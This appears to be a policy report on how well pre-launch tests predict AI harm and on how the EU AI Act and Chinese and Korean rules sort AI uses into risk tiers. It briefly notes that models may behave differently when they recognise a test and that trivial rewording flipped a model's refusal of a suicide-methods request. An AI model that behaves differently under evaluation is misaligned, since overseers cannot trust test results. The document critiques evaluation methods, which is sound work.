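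Recruiting people takes time, so developers would like to use simulated patients. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their results were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients chose care 10 points more accurately in one scenario than in another, people using GPT-4o or Llama 3 did only about 3 points better. Simulated patients' accuracy in naming conditions was unrelated to that of real participants. Questions from medical licensing exams were no more useful. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

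These results count heavily against using simulated patients to find a product's weak spots. They are weaker evidence about choosing between products, because a study of three models cannot establish whether the one with the best laboratory score also serves its users best. The participants were also paid £2.25 to role-play being ill, and real patients could do better or worse. A person in real pain knows where it hurts but may be too frightened to describe it well.

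All three models are now old, and nobody seems to have published results from a repeat study with newer models and members of the public. Syfrah lists a registered trial that assigns laypeople either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine. For now, the evidence on newer systems is indirect.

*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and found that a patient's way of speaking did not change the diagnosis. That rules out one possible cause of failure. But no patients took part, so the study did not test whether patients would leave out symptoms that the models need for a diagnosis.

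Users' own knowledge may matter more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that 77.5% of students' top diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without one. The students presumably knew which details to give the model and which of its suggestions to take seriously. A test with medical students would therefore have been a poor substitute for a test with the public.

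In the study closest to ordinary use, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients at a clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians watching never had to halt a conversation on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which ran at one hospital and had no comparison group. With no halts among 98 patients, the true rate of halts could still be as high as about 3%. Taking a history under supervision is also easier than telling someone at home whether to call an ambulance.

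### A letter or a sentence

The way evaluators collect an answer can change the result, even when no users are involved. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health with prompts that required it to choose one of four lettered urgency levels, rely only on the message and ask no questions. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that people are supposed to ask follow-up questions and add context.

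In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection. They couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they used general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their first experiment, they gave five models the same asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times when it had to reply with a letter, and recommended it all 25 times when it could reply in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

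Their second experiment is evidence against this apparent proof that the lettered format created the failures. They ran all 60 original reference cases through six models, and answers in prose did slightly worse. The models chose an acceptable level of urgency in 81.8% of cases with the original prompts, and in 78.7% when the case was written in a patient's own style and the answer was in prose. On the four emergency cases, the apparent share of missed emergencies rose from 17% to 50%.

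Whether these were misses depends on the scale. Every one of those prose answers recommended same-day care, but the scale offered only "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", so the scorers had to choose the less urgent class. Many answers also told the patient to check something first and go to hospital if the result was bad. In a real conversation the patient could report back, but the test ended after one reply.

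Doctors also disagree about the right answer. A physician reviewed 15 of the hardest answers, and the physician's judgement fell within the test's accepted range in only 6. When experts differ this much, a model's score partly measures whether it agrees with the doctors who wrote the test.

None of this shows that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it, and four emergency cases are too few to estimate how often any product misses emergencies. They sensibly recommend that anyone making a safety claim should report how much the result changes with the wording, the answer format and the scoring method. This takes little extra work for a provider with a working test, since it can rerun the same cases automatically. John Mafi, a physician quoted by Advisory Board, would go further and require a controlled trial before any chatbot helps make life-affecting decisions.

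### When the setting changes the ranking

Good scores on general benchmarks don't guarantee good work in a particular setting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standard it applies to its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met that standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index.

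*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives reasons why benchmark results may not predict performance in use. Benchmarks mostly cover tasks that are easy to grade, their designers often choose them to separate new models from old ones, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch's tasks, which include graphic design and planning research, require a model to gather context and use tools.

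Epoch's result supports scenario-based evaluation, because a test in the intended setting revealed shortcomings that a high general score doesn't show. The result doesn't show how well the same models would do in a law firm or a hospital. Epoch is a single employer with a small set of tasks, and its staff know their own standards better than outsiders do. The test also measured the quality of the models' work rather than whether they caused harm.

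A customer choosing between two products needs a test to rank them correctly more than to give their exact failure rates, but a change of setting can alter the ranking. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, compared how safely models behave with and without a realistic setting. They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, covering the four risks in the EU's code of practice, and gave them to 18 models in several forms. They first used the request as published, then reworded it, changed its tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer, and finally embedded it in a scenario with a job description for the model, invented documents and a believable reason for asking. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

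| Model | Bare request | Reworded or reframed | In a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 |

Seven of the 18 models looked safer in scenarios than on bare requests, and eleven looked less safe, though one of the eleven barely changed. Because the changes go in both directions, a regulator can't correct scores on bare requests by subtracting a fixed amount. Qwen 3.7 Flash did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on bare requests but almost 24 points worse in scenarios, so a firm that chose between them based on bare requests would have picked the model that behaved worse in scenarios.

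Rewording, by contrast, never changed a model's average score by more than 3.5 points. But the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points when Emmerson and colleagues counted only each item's worst result across all the altered versions. The worst result is the one that matters if a persistent user can try several approaches.

The scenarios also have weaknesses. A language model wrote them, and a human judge who checked 32 found that four no longer tested the same harm as the original request. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, three of eight no longer did. The full example in the paper casts the model as a propaganda system that works "without external compliance or ethical constraints", which is not typical of a workplace. A scenario can add realistic detail and still lack rigour, in the terms Mougan and colleagues use to judge evaluations. The study shows that context matters a great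 deal, but it has no record of what these models do for real customers and does not establish that its scenarios provide the right context.

### Prediction without a theory

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that better tests won't solve the problem of predicting how AI behaves in use. Google had offered car crash tests as a model for AI. If a car protects its passengers at 100 kilometres an hour, engineers can be confident that it will also do so at 60, because physics explains how speed, mass and construction affect the result. There is no comparable theory for language models. A model may pass a test by relying on some accidental feature of the questions, and nobody knows which changes in the input will affect its behaviour. The paper concludes that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee safe behaviour after launch and may give false assurance.

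To show this, they took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters and punctuation but not the meaning. They gave every version to 11 models, which produced 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 points between the best and worst wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20. One small model refused a request about suicide methods in one version and answered it in another.

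The experiment shows that a score from a single wording is unreliable, but not that tests have no predictive value. All 11 models were fairly small and available for anybody to download. Even with a 5-point range, a regulator could distinguish a model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests from one that refuses 60%. Testers can also measure the variation, as Stanovsky and colleagues did, and report it with the result.

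Useful predictions don't always require a theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Drug trials can predict a medicine's effects without a full explanation because they are run on patients like those who will take it. Scenario tests can also be predictive if their conversations resemble a random sample of the conversations people will have with the AI. Most benchmarks aren't designed to do this. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

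Even an ideal sample has to be very large to rule out rare failures. If 300 randomly chosen conversations contain no dangerous advice, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. In a service with 100,000 conversations a month, a 1% rate would mean dangerous advice in 1,000 of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 conversations with no failures. Testing before launch can therefore catch common failures like those Bean and colleagues found, but it will usually miss rare ones, even when they are fatal. Stanovsky and colleagues are right that crash tests avoid this limit, because physics lets engineers extend one result to many situations.

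They propose instead to sort applications into two tiers without using benchmark scores. In high-risk uses such as diagnosis or legal decisions, a human expert would have to oversee the system, and auditors would check its real outputs. Low-risk uses such as summarising text would need only warnings and disclaimers.

Oversight has an advantage over testing, because an attentive expert can catch a failure that nobody predicted. But whether the expert will be attentive is also an empirical question. Stanovsky and colleagues themselves worry that reviewers will become a rubber stamp. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse in both cases than the AI alone. The only way to learn whether a particular doctor and system work well together is to run a scenario test, in which they work through realistic cases.

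Oversight can also burden innovation more than testing does. Suppose a clinician paid $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each conversation with the chest-pain service. That costs $5 per conversation, so after 20,000 conversations the provider has spent $100,000, the price of the scenario test in the earlier examples. The checks continue to cost money for as long as the service runs. A provider would have good reason to pay for the test if strong results allowed it to have clinicians check only the doubtful cases, but a rule that ignored test results would remove that reason.

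### Uses nobody listed, and products that change

A test can cover only the situations its designers thought of. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that generated scenarios cannot reproduce the full range of real settings, a problem developers of self-driving cars also face. ARIA's organisers listed television, meals and travel, none of which would have covered a field tester asking about a sudden pain in the arm. Letting people talk freely helps a little, and NIST included an open session in which field testers could ask about any topic. Providers can also turn surprising conversations after launch into new test cases, but this doesn't protect the users who have already received bad advice.

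Products also change after the test. A provider may rewrite the instructions, connect a new tool or switch to a newer model, and the model's developer may alter its safeguards without telling those who use it. Epoch's two rounds of testing suggest how quickly results can go out of date. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. By mid-November the developers of both models had released successors, so the October scores no longer described their latest models. An upgrade can also make a product worse at a particular job even if it improves the product on average, so a provider can't assume that a newer model will pass a test its predecessor passed.

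Rerunning scripted cases after every change takes little effort and will catch some of these problems. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that it won't catch them all, because a new version could score just as well on the scripted cases and still give the public poor explanations. Someone also has to repeat the part of the test with human participants, at least after major changes.

Testing with human participants may be cheaper than critics fear. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. That excludes the researchers' salaries, the software, and the seven doctors who prepared the cases and answers, which together must have cost far more. But a provider pays most of those costs only once. When its product changes, the provider can reuse the cases and scoring with new participants, as long as nobody has trained the new model on those cases.

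## Whether uses can be sorted into the right tier

A test that predicts harm well protects nobody if the law puts the product in a tier that doesn't require the test, as happened with companion chatbots. The opposite mistake makes a firm pay to test a harmless product. Either mistake can happen because someone misreads a sensible category or because the category itself doesn't match the danger. Better guidance can prevent misreadings, but fixing a bad category requires changing the law.

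### The tiers in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*. At the top level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, from December 2026, "nudification" apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk uses, the next level down, are legal but carry many duties. Some other systems, including chatbots, have only transparency duties, and the rest have almost no duties under the Act.

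A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through older product-safety laws. If these laws require an outside body to assess a product before sale, such as a medical device or a lift, then AI that is the product or one of its safety components is high-risk. The second is through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

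The film chatbot only has to disclose that it is a machine. The chest-pain service is probably high-risk, either as a medical device or because Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients. The tiers can also overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers has to both disclose that it is a machine and meet the high-risk requirements. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models apply whatever tier a product is in.

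A system's tier depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. The provider therefore writes the description that determines its system's tier. Because advertising counts, a firm can't advertise a tool to recruiters and disclaim recruitment in the small print. But a general chatbot whose maker never mentions hiring is not high-risk, even though a manager can paste forty CVs into it and ask for the best five. Under Article 25, an employer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, though few small employers are likely to know that.

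### One hiring tool, feature by feature

Annex III covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, but recruitment software does many different tasks, which makes it harder to classify. The table applies the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to features that a start-up might put into a hiring tool, as if each were a separate product.

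| Feature | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a job description from tasks and skills that a recruiter has listed | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Works out for itself which qualifications the job needs | High-risk | Affects who can succeed |
| Flags discriminatory wording in adverts, using terms that experts have defined | Not on the list | Recruits and selects nobody |
| Converts CVs to one format and sorts degrees into standard classes | Can be exempt | Preparatory task |
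| Searches databases for people who meet a recruiter's criteria | High-risk | Filters candidates |
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | Evaluates candidates |

The exemptions come from Article 6(3), which removes a system from the high-risk tier if it meets any one of four conditions.

One exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify, because that is a judgement about the case. A second exemption covers tools that improve work a person has already finished, such as a program that finds contradictions in a recruiter's written assessment. It does not cover a program that reaches a substantially different conclusion.

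The third exemption lets a system compare completed decisions with earlier ones and point out departures from the pattern, as long as a person then properly reviews them. The last exemption covers preparation for an assessment, so a tool can give the recruiter general information, such as the relevant law, but cannot recommend a candidate.

Under a further rule, these exemptions rarely apply to tools that assess people. A system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles individuals, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour. The rule protects recruiters as well as applicants, so a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

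Human review doesn't lower the tier either. The European Commission says that human involvement can't change what a system is for, and that human oversight is itself one of the duties in the high-risk tier. A start-up therefore can't avoid the tier by arguing that its ranking is only advice because a recruiter makes the final choice. In the EU, the provider determines the tier before launch from the tool's intended task, which spares regulators part of the problem that Colorado's draft rules create. Under those rules, the state has to decide whether a program influenced a loan officer who agreed with it.

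The start-up also cannot gain an exemption by splitting the product into modules that would each be exempt on their own. If the modules' combined output materially influences a decision about a person, they count as one system under the guidelines.

Some of the lines between tiers are very fine. A tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if the recruiter supplies the qualifications, but high-risk if the tool suggests them. The distinction matters because a tool that learned from past hiring could suggest requirements that exclude the same people as before. But adding a button that suggests qualifications is a small software update, and a developer could easily ship it without asking a lawyer whether it moves the product up a tier.

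The database search is the most debatable entry. The recruiter chooses the criteria, and the tool finds people who match them, much as an ordinary search engine would. Critics of the Act could reasonably call its inclusion overreach. The argument for including it is that people the search leaves out never learn the vacancy existed, so they can't complain or go to court.

A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the documents, but nobody has to approve them first. In the general part of the guidelines, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

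### What the high-risk label then requires

If the start-up keeps the ranking feature, it must run a risk-management process for the life of the product. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, the start-up must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also use data that represent the people and places the tool is for, check for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system to log events automatically. The instructions for employers must include the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

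The provider must also test the system before launch, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. This requirement amounts to scenario-based evaluation, although it doesn't use that term. For a ranking tool, a sensible test would be to submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the name changes the ranking.

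The Act does not say how large a difference is too large. One provider could set its limit at 2% of pairs and another at 10%, and both could claim to have tested properly. Technical standards are supposed to narrow that range, but most don't exist yet. For hiring tools, the provider also checks its own compliance, with no outside assessor. The start-up therefore decides both which tier it is in and what counts as a pass, and an authority might review those decisions only after something has gone wrong.

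### How often the answer is unclear

In early 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify more than 100 AI systems that businesses were using. Its *AI Act* (2023) reports that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. Between 18% and 58% of the sample could therefore have been high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases were resolved. appliedAI grouped those cases under critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product-safety law.

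Those figures are out of date because the study used draft versions of the law. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which holds the 2023 classifications, also cautions that they don't account for the Article 6(3) exemptions and come mainly from industry. The figures still show how uncertain a company would have been if it had tried to plan ahead.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a much larger study from the appliedAI Institute, covers the final Act. It uses public descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German start-ups. A language model proposed a tier for each use, and legal experts reviewed the results. The researchers gave each start-up the tier of its riskiest use. They could not classify 69 start-ups (11%). Of the other 559, 142 were high-risk (25.4%), 147 had transparency duties (26.3%) and 270 were low-risk (48.3%). None had a banned product.

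The samples, the methods and the law all differ, so the drop from 40% to 11% does not mean that classification has become that much easier. Some of the remaining doubt came from vague websites. For instance, the researchers couldn't tell whether a news-monitoring agent wrote its own text, but the firm that built it would know.

Other cases would be hard for the firm to classify too, because the risk tier depends on how its customers use the software. Software that predicts when a machine will need repair may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, which is part of the energy supply. A shift-planning tool may be low-risk if it works from expected customer numbers but high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. The Act assumes that the provider knows the product's purpose at launch, but a start-up that sells the same software to several industries may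 not know it yet.

The appliedAI Institute concludes that the share of high-risk AI applications among German start-ups is far higher than the 5% to 15% the Commission estimated for AI applications in 2021. However, the Commission counted applications while the Institute counted firms by their riskiest one, which weakens the comparison. The start-ups had 3.9 uses each on average. If each use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, which is well inside the Commission's range, about a quarter of firms would have at least one high-risk use. Start-ups tend to specialise, so their high-risk uses probably cluster in fewer firms, which means the share of uses is likely to be higher than 7%. But the study also left out the Article 6(3) exemptions, which would lower the share.

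The two studies measure how often informed people can't decide which tier a use belongs in. Researchers can't yet measure how often people confidently choose the wrong tier, because no court has ruled on these categories and there are no right answers to compare with. Those mistakes matter more than indecision, because a firm that wrongly believes it is low-risk has no reason to ask anyone.

### A closed list or a general principle

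Martin Ebers, a law professor, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Act would missort uses even if every provider read it correctly. He supports risk-based regulation but thinks the Act only partly delivers it, because its categories are broad and fixed in advance, rest on little empirical evidence, and ignore a system's benefits.

The Commission's draft guidelines support him on an important point. According to the guidelines, a listed use can leave the high-risk tier only through the four conditions in Article 6(3), with no separate assessment of whether a particular system is dangerous. Test results therefore affect whether a product complies with its tier's requirements, but not which tier it is in. The start-up's ranking tool would remain high-risk even if an excellent field trial showed that it treated every group fairly, and a rival's exempt CV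 converter could remain exempt even if it garbled foreign degrees and people missed out on interviews as a result.

There are reasons to keep a tool in its tier even when it tests well. If good results let a provider leave the tier, it would no longer have to monitor the tool or keep logs, even though the next update could make those results out of date. Firms would also have a strong incentive to choose easy tests. But a tier that ignores all evidence about the individual product can't be proportionate in Mougan and colleagues' sense, because the regulator never weighs the burden against that evidence.

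The Commission can change the list, but only slowly and within limits. Article 7 lets it add uses that are at least as risky as those already listed, after considering factors such as how vulnerable users are, whether they can opt out, whether the harm is reversible, and the system's benefits. Companion chatbots for teenagers would do badly on several of these factors. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and companionship doesn't appear to belong to any of them. Adding these chatbots would take new legislation unless someone can present them as something else.

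A law could instead replace the list with a general principle that any AI system likely to cause serious harm must be thoroughly tested, and have each provider apply the Article 7 factors to its own product. This would cover companion chatbots from the start and might exclude a trivial database search. EU data-protection law already works this way, requiring an impact assessment whenever a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms.

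A vague rule leaves companies unsure which tier a product belongs in. Suppose two competent lawyers each give the answer a court would eventually give in 85% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. One would be right and the other wrong on about 25.5% of products. A large company can pay for a third opinion, but a start-up may drop the product or follow whichever lawyer gave the answer it wanted. Choosing the answer it wanted is worse for the public, and is quite likely when the provider judges its own case under a vague rule.

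Regulation by general principles also tends to produce lists. Data-protection law requires national authorities to publish lists of the operations that need an assessment, because firms want to know whether they need one.

Combining a list with a general principle looks better than using either alone. The list would settle the ordinary cases, and a regulator could use the principle to designate a dangerous product that the list had missed. The Act already gives the Commission this kind of power over general-purpose models that fall below the computing threshold. Most firms would keep the certainty of a list if only the regulator could use the principle, and only for products already causing concern. The regulator could then act without waiting for a new law, though the public would still have to wait for somebody to notice the danger.

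### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for Annex III uses now begin on December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in regulated products begin on August 2, 2028, a delay of 12 months.

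The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment itself, gives as its reasons that the technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise and assess providers were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Act also required the Commission to issue guidelines on classification by February 2, 2026, but the draft did not appear until May 19.

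The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger somebody. This seems to address the British government's complaint, which Park cited, about software that checks machinery for superficial scratches. The four exemptions in Article 6(3) are unchanged. Providers that claim one must still register their systems, but they can submit less information.

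The new ban on nudification apps departs from the Act's usual logic by covering more than systems intended to make nudified images. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make them, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider can't avoid the ban by describing its product as a general image editor. Legislators could write other categories in the same way. For example, a rule for chatbots that foreseeably become companions to children and lack safeguards for users in crisis would have covered Character.AI, however the company described its product.

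In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real and writes that it "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". A provider that couldn't comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new date arrives. She adds that standards written for every sector at once may suit none, since a rule that works in health care can mean little in policing. She also says that few outside bodies are qualified to assess products under several laws together.

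Raposo welcomes the new ban as a specific answer to a demonstrable problem. The unsolved problems she lists concern standards, assessment procedures and the computing threshold for models. She doesn't argue that Annex III contains the wrong uses, so her criticism adds to Ebers's without repeating it. With the standards in place, the start-up would know how to test its ranking tool, but companion chatbots would still be missing from Annex III.

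She may be too harsh about the delay. Without standards, the start-up would have had to guess in August 2026 what counted as an adequate test, and it might have had to redo the work later. The extra time will help if the standards organisations use it to write them, and the one standard published so far is a modest sign that they might.

The delay also leaves people outside the industry with 16 more months of hiring tools that are not subject to the Act's testing duties. In *The AI Omnibus*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch calls the amendment a rollback of safeguards before they even apply. It also objects to the wider permission to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, which the European Parliament and Council extended so that more firms could look for bias. Employers and providers of exempt tools may now use such data where this is strictly necessary and they meet conditions on security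 and deletion. The danger AlgorithmWatch sees is real, but a firm can hardly find out whether its tool rejects one ethnic group more often if it may not record anyone's ethnicity.

The high-risk duties have never applied, so nobody knows how many providers will claim an exemption, how often authorities will disagree with them, or whether firms will remove useful features to stay in a lower tier. It is also too early to say whether the duties will reduce the harm done by high-risk products.

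Officials could eventually use the register of exempt systems to answer part of this question at little cost. If they drew 300 entries at random, reviewed the documents and found 30 wrongly exempt, they could estimate the error rate at 10%, plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points. The sample would miss providers who never registered their product because they didn't realise it was on the list. To find them, officials would have to look at products on the market, as the German researchers did.

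### Grades in China and South Korea

China has no single law like the AI Act. Its government dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda and has relied on narrower rules and technical standards. Its 2023 measures on generative AI called for "classified and graded" supervision but did not define the grades. In July 2026 a national standards committee, TC260, published a draft that would define them, according to the business publication China Briefing.

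Under the draft, a developer or operator first classifies an application in three respects:

- its setting, such as finance, health care or education
- its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something by itself
- how capable and autonomous the AI is

The application is then graded as low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major risk, according to how likely harm is and how severe it would be. An appendix lists risks to computer systems, information, the physical world and people's thinking, along with ethical risks. When more than one grade could apply, the strictest applies.

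Including capability means that products are sorted partly by something the EU handles mostly through separate duties for models. A very autonomous agent could receive a high grade in an otherwise harmless setting. The category for effects on people's thinking also lets an assessor record the harm a companion chatbot might do, which Annex III does not. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 had already added loss of control over AI to the dangers it tracks in September 2025.

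Letting the strictest grade prevail tends to make final grades too high. If assessors grade each of the five kinds of risk independently, with a 10% chance of overrating each one, they have a 41% chance of overrating at least one. An overestimate in one area can raise the final grade, while an underestimate often makes no difference because another area sets the grade. This bias is reasonable if missed dangers do much more harm than needless tests, but it will put some film chatbots in too strict a tier.

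For now, the grades themselves would impose no duties. Standards like this are normally recommendations, although China Briefing notes that regulators often use them as the benchmark for binding laws and that state-owned companies may require suppliers to meet them. It also expects companies to design their products around a target grade. They could do this by adding real safeguards or by rewording the description.

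China's binding rules instead sort AI by what it does. Since 2021 the government has written separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media such as deepfakes, generative AI and, most recently, services that imitate human interaction. A companion chatbot falls under the most recent rules whether its maker calls it a game, a friend or a wellness aid. Writing rules one technology at a time lets a government respond to a new danger without revising a whole statute. But a chatbot that generates text, recommends videos and acts like a friend may have to comply with several sets of rules.

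South Korea combines a list with a general test. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. A company must check in advance whether its product qualifies, and if it is unsure, it can ask the science ministry to confirm. The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines, so there has been little enforcement yet. But an official answer before launch would help the German start-ups whose products nobody could classify, and it would cost a regulator far less than testing those products.

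## What lighter and heavier tiers do to innovation and safety

The EU's high-risk duties have not begun, so nobody can yet compare AI products before and after they entered that tier. The closest substitute is evidence from American medical devices. Since 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted devices into three risk classes, and it has moved some types to a lighter class while similar types did not move. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) used these moves to measure how a tier affects invention, competition and injuries.

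### Moving medical devices down a class

Makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, generally only have to register their factories. A Class II device normally needs FDA clearance, which requires showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A Class III device needs full approval, supported by clinical evidence. Rogers cites a survey in which firms put their average FDA-related costs at $24 million for clearance and $75 million for approval. Most of the 204 firms were young companies estimating their own costs, and makers of simple products probably spend far less.

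Twelve of the moves shifted a type of device, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II. Many more, in 1996 and 1998, shifted low-risk types from Class II to Class I. Rogers set aside the moves from Class III that manufacturers had requested, because a firm may ask for a lighter class when it already has a product waiting. Patent applications for those devices jumped in the year of the announcement.

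Patenting grows in most fields anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Rogers instead used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in patenting for devices that moved and subtracts the change for similar devices that did not. For example, if yearly patent applications rose from 8 to 25 for a moved device and from 8 to 13 for comparable devices, the estimated effect would be 17 minus 5, or 12 applications a year. Because the FDA moved devices at different dates, Rogers built a separate comparison for each move and then pooled, or "stacked", them. Otherwise, a device that had already moved could have served as the benchmark for one that moved later.

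The method works only if the comparison devices show what would have happened without the move. Rogers tried three comparison groups: devices with a similar earlier record, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA moved only after the study period. Rogers prefers the first group, labeled "matched" in the table. Over the decade before a move, patenting followed much the same path in the moved and matched devices.

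| Yearly figure per type of device | Before the move | Change against matched devices | Change against the other two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Class III to II** | | | |
| Patent applications | 8.25 | +11.62 | +23.46 to +24.93 |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00 | +3.05 to +3.20 |
| Firms making their first FDA submission | 0.07 | +0.42 | +0.44 to +0.45 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 | +2.86 to +3.07 |
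| **Class II to I** | | | |
| Patent applications | 16.46 | +10.35 | +32.26 to +34.82 |
| Firms patenting for the first time | 7.45 | +5.38 | +11.68 to +12.71 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77 | −1.12 to −3.39 |

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patent applications and device submissions rose by about 140% to 315% in the matched comparison. The number of firms making their first submission rose by 600%, but from a low base. A typical device type went from one such firm every 14 years to one every two years. Later patents also drew more citations, so the increase was not just in trivial patents. One contact lens patent that followed the move was worth an estimated $930 million.

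The moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects. About 72% more new firms applied for patents, but the overall rise in patents was too uncertain in the matched comparison to distinguish from zero. Outpatient procedures that used the devices became cheaper for patients and insurers. Rogers reports a 32% fall, but the underlying estimate is −0.32 on a logarithmic scale, or about 27%. The fall was about 13% when professional medical coders, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures.

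### Whether more people got hurt

Rogers accurately reports no consistent, statistically significant change in serious adverse events after moves from Class III to Class II, but the results are less reassuring than that suggests. In all three comparisons, the estimated rise in hospitalisations is about three a year per device type, from a starting level of one every four years. The rise is significant in the matched comparison, and is not significant in the other two only because those estimates are less precise.

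Cheaper entry probably put more devices into use, which could explain the rise in hospitalisations even if the devices were no more dangerous. If use rose as fast as hospitalisations, each device was as safe as before. Rogers could not compare the two for Class III devices because too few could be linked to procedures in the insurance records. The study therefore does not show whether devices became less safe as innovation increased.

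For moves from Class II to Class I, Rogers estimates that hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% compared with what would otherwise have happened. Deaths probably fell too. Oddly, the estimated falls exceed the starting level. A device type with 0.14 hospitalisations a year cannot have 1.77 fewer, so reports about the comparison devices must have risen steeply while those about the moved devices did not.

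In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the study, Fiedler, who works on health policy at the Brookings Institution, cautions that the FDA's adverse event database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just when the agency was moving many devices to Class I. If the new reports concerned the comparison devices more often, the moved devices would look safer without being safer. Similar trends before 1996 don't rule this out, because the database recorded so few events then.

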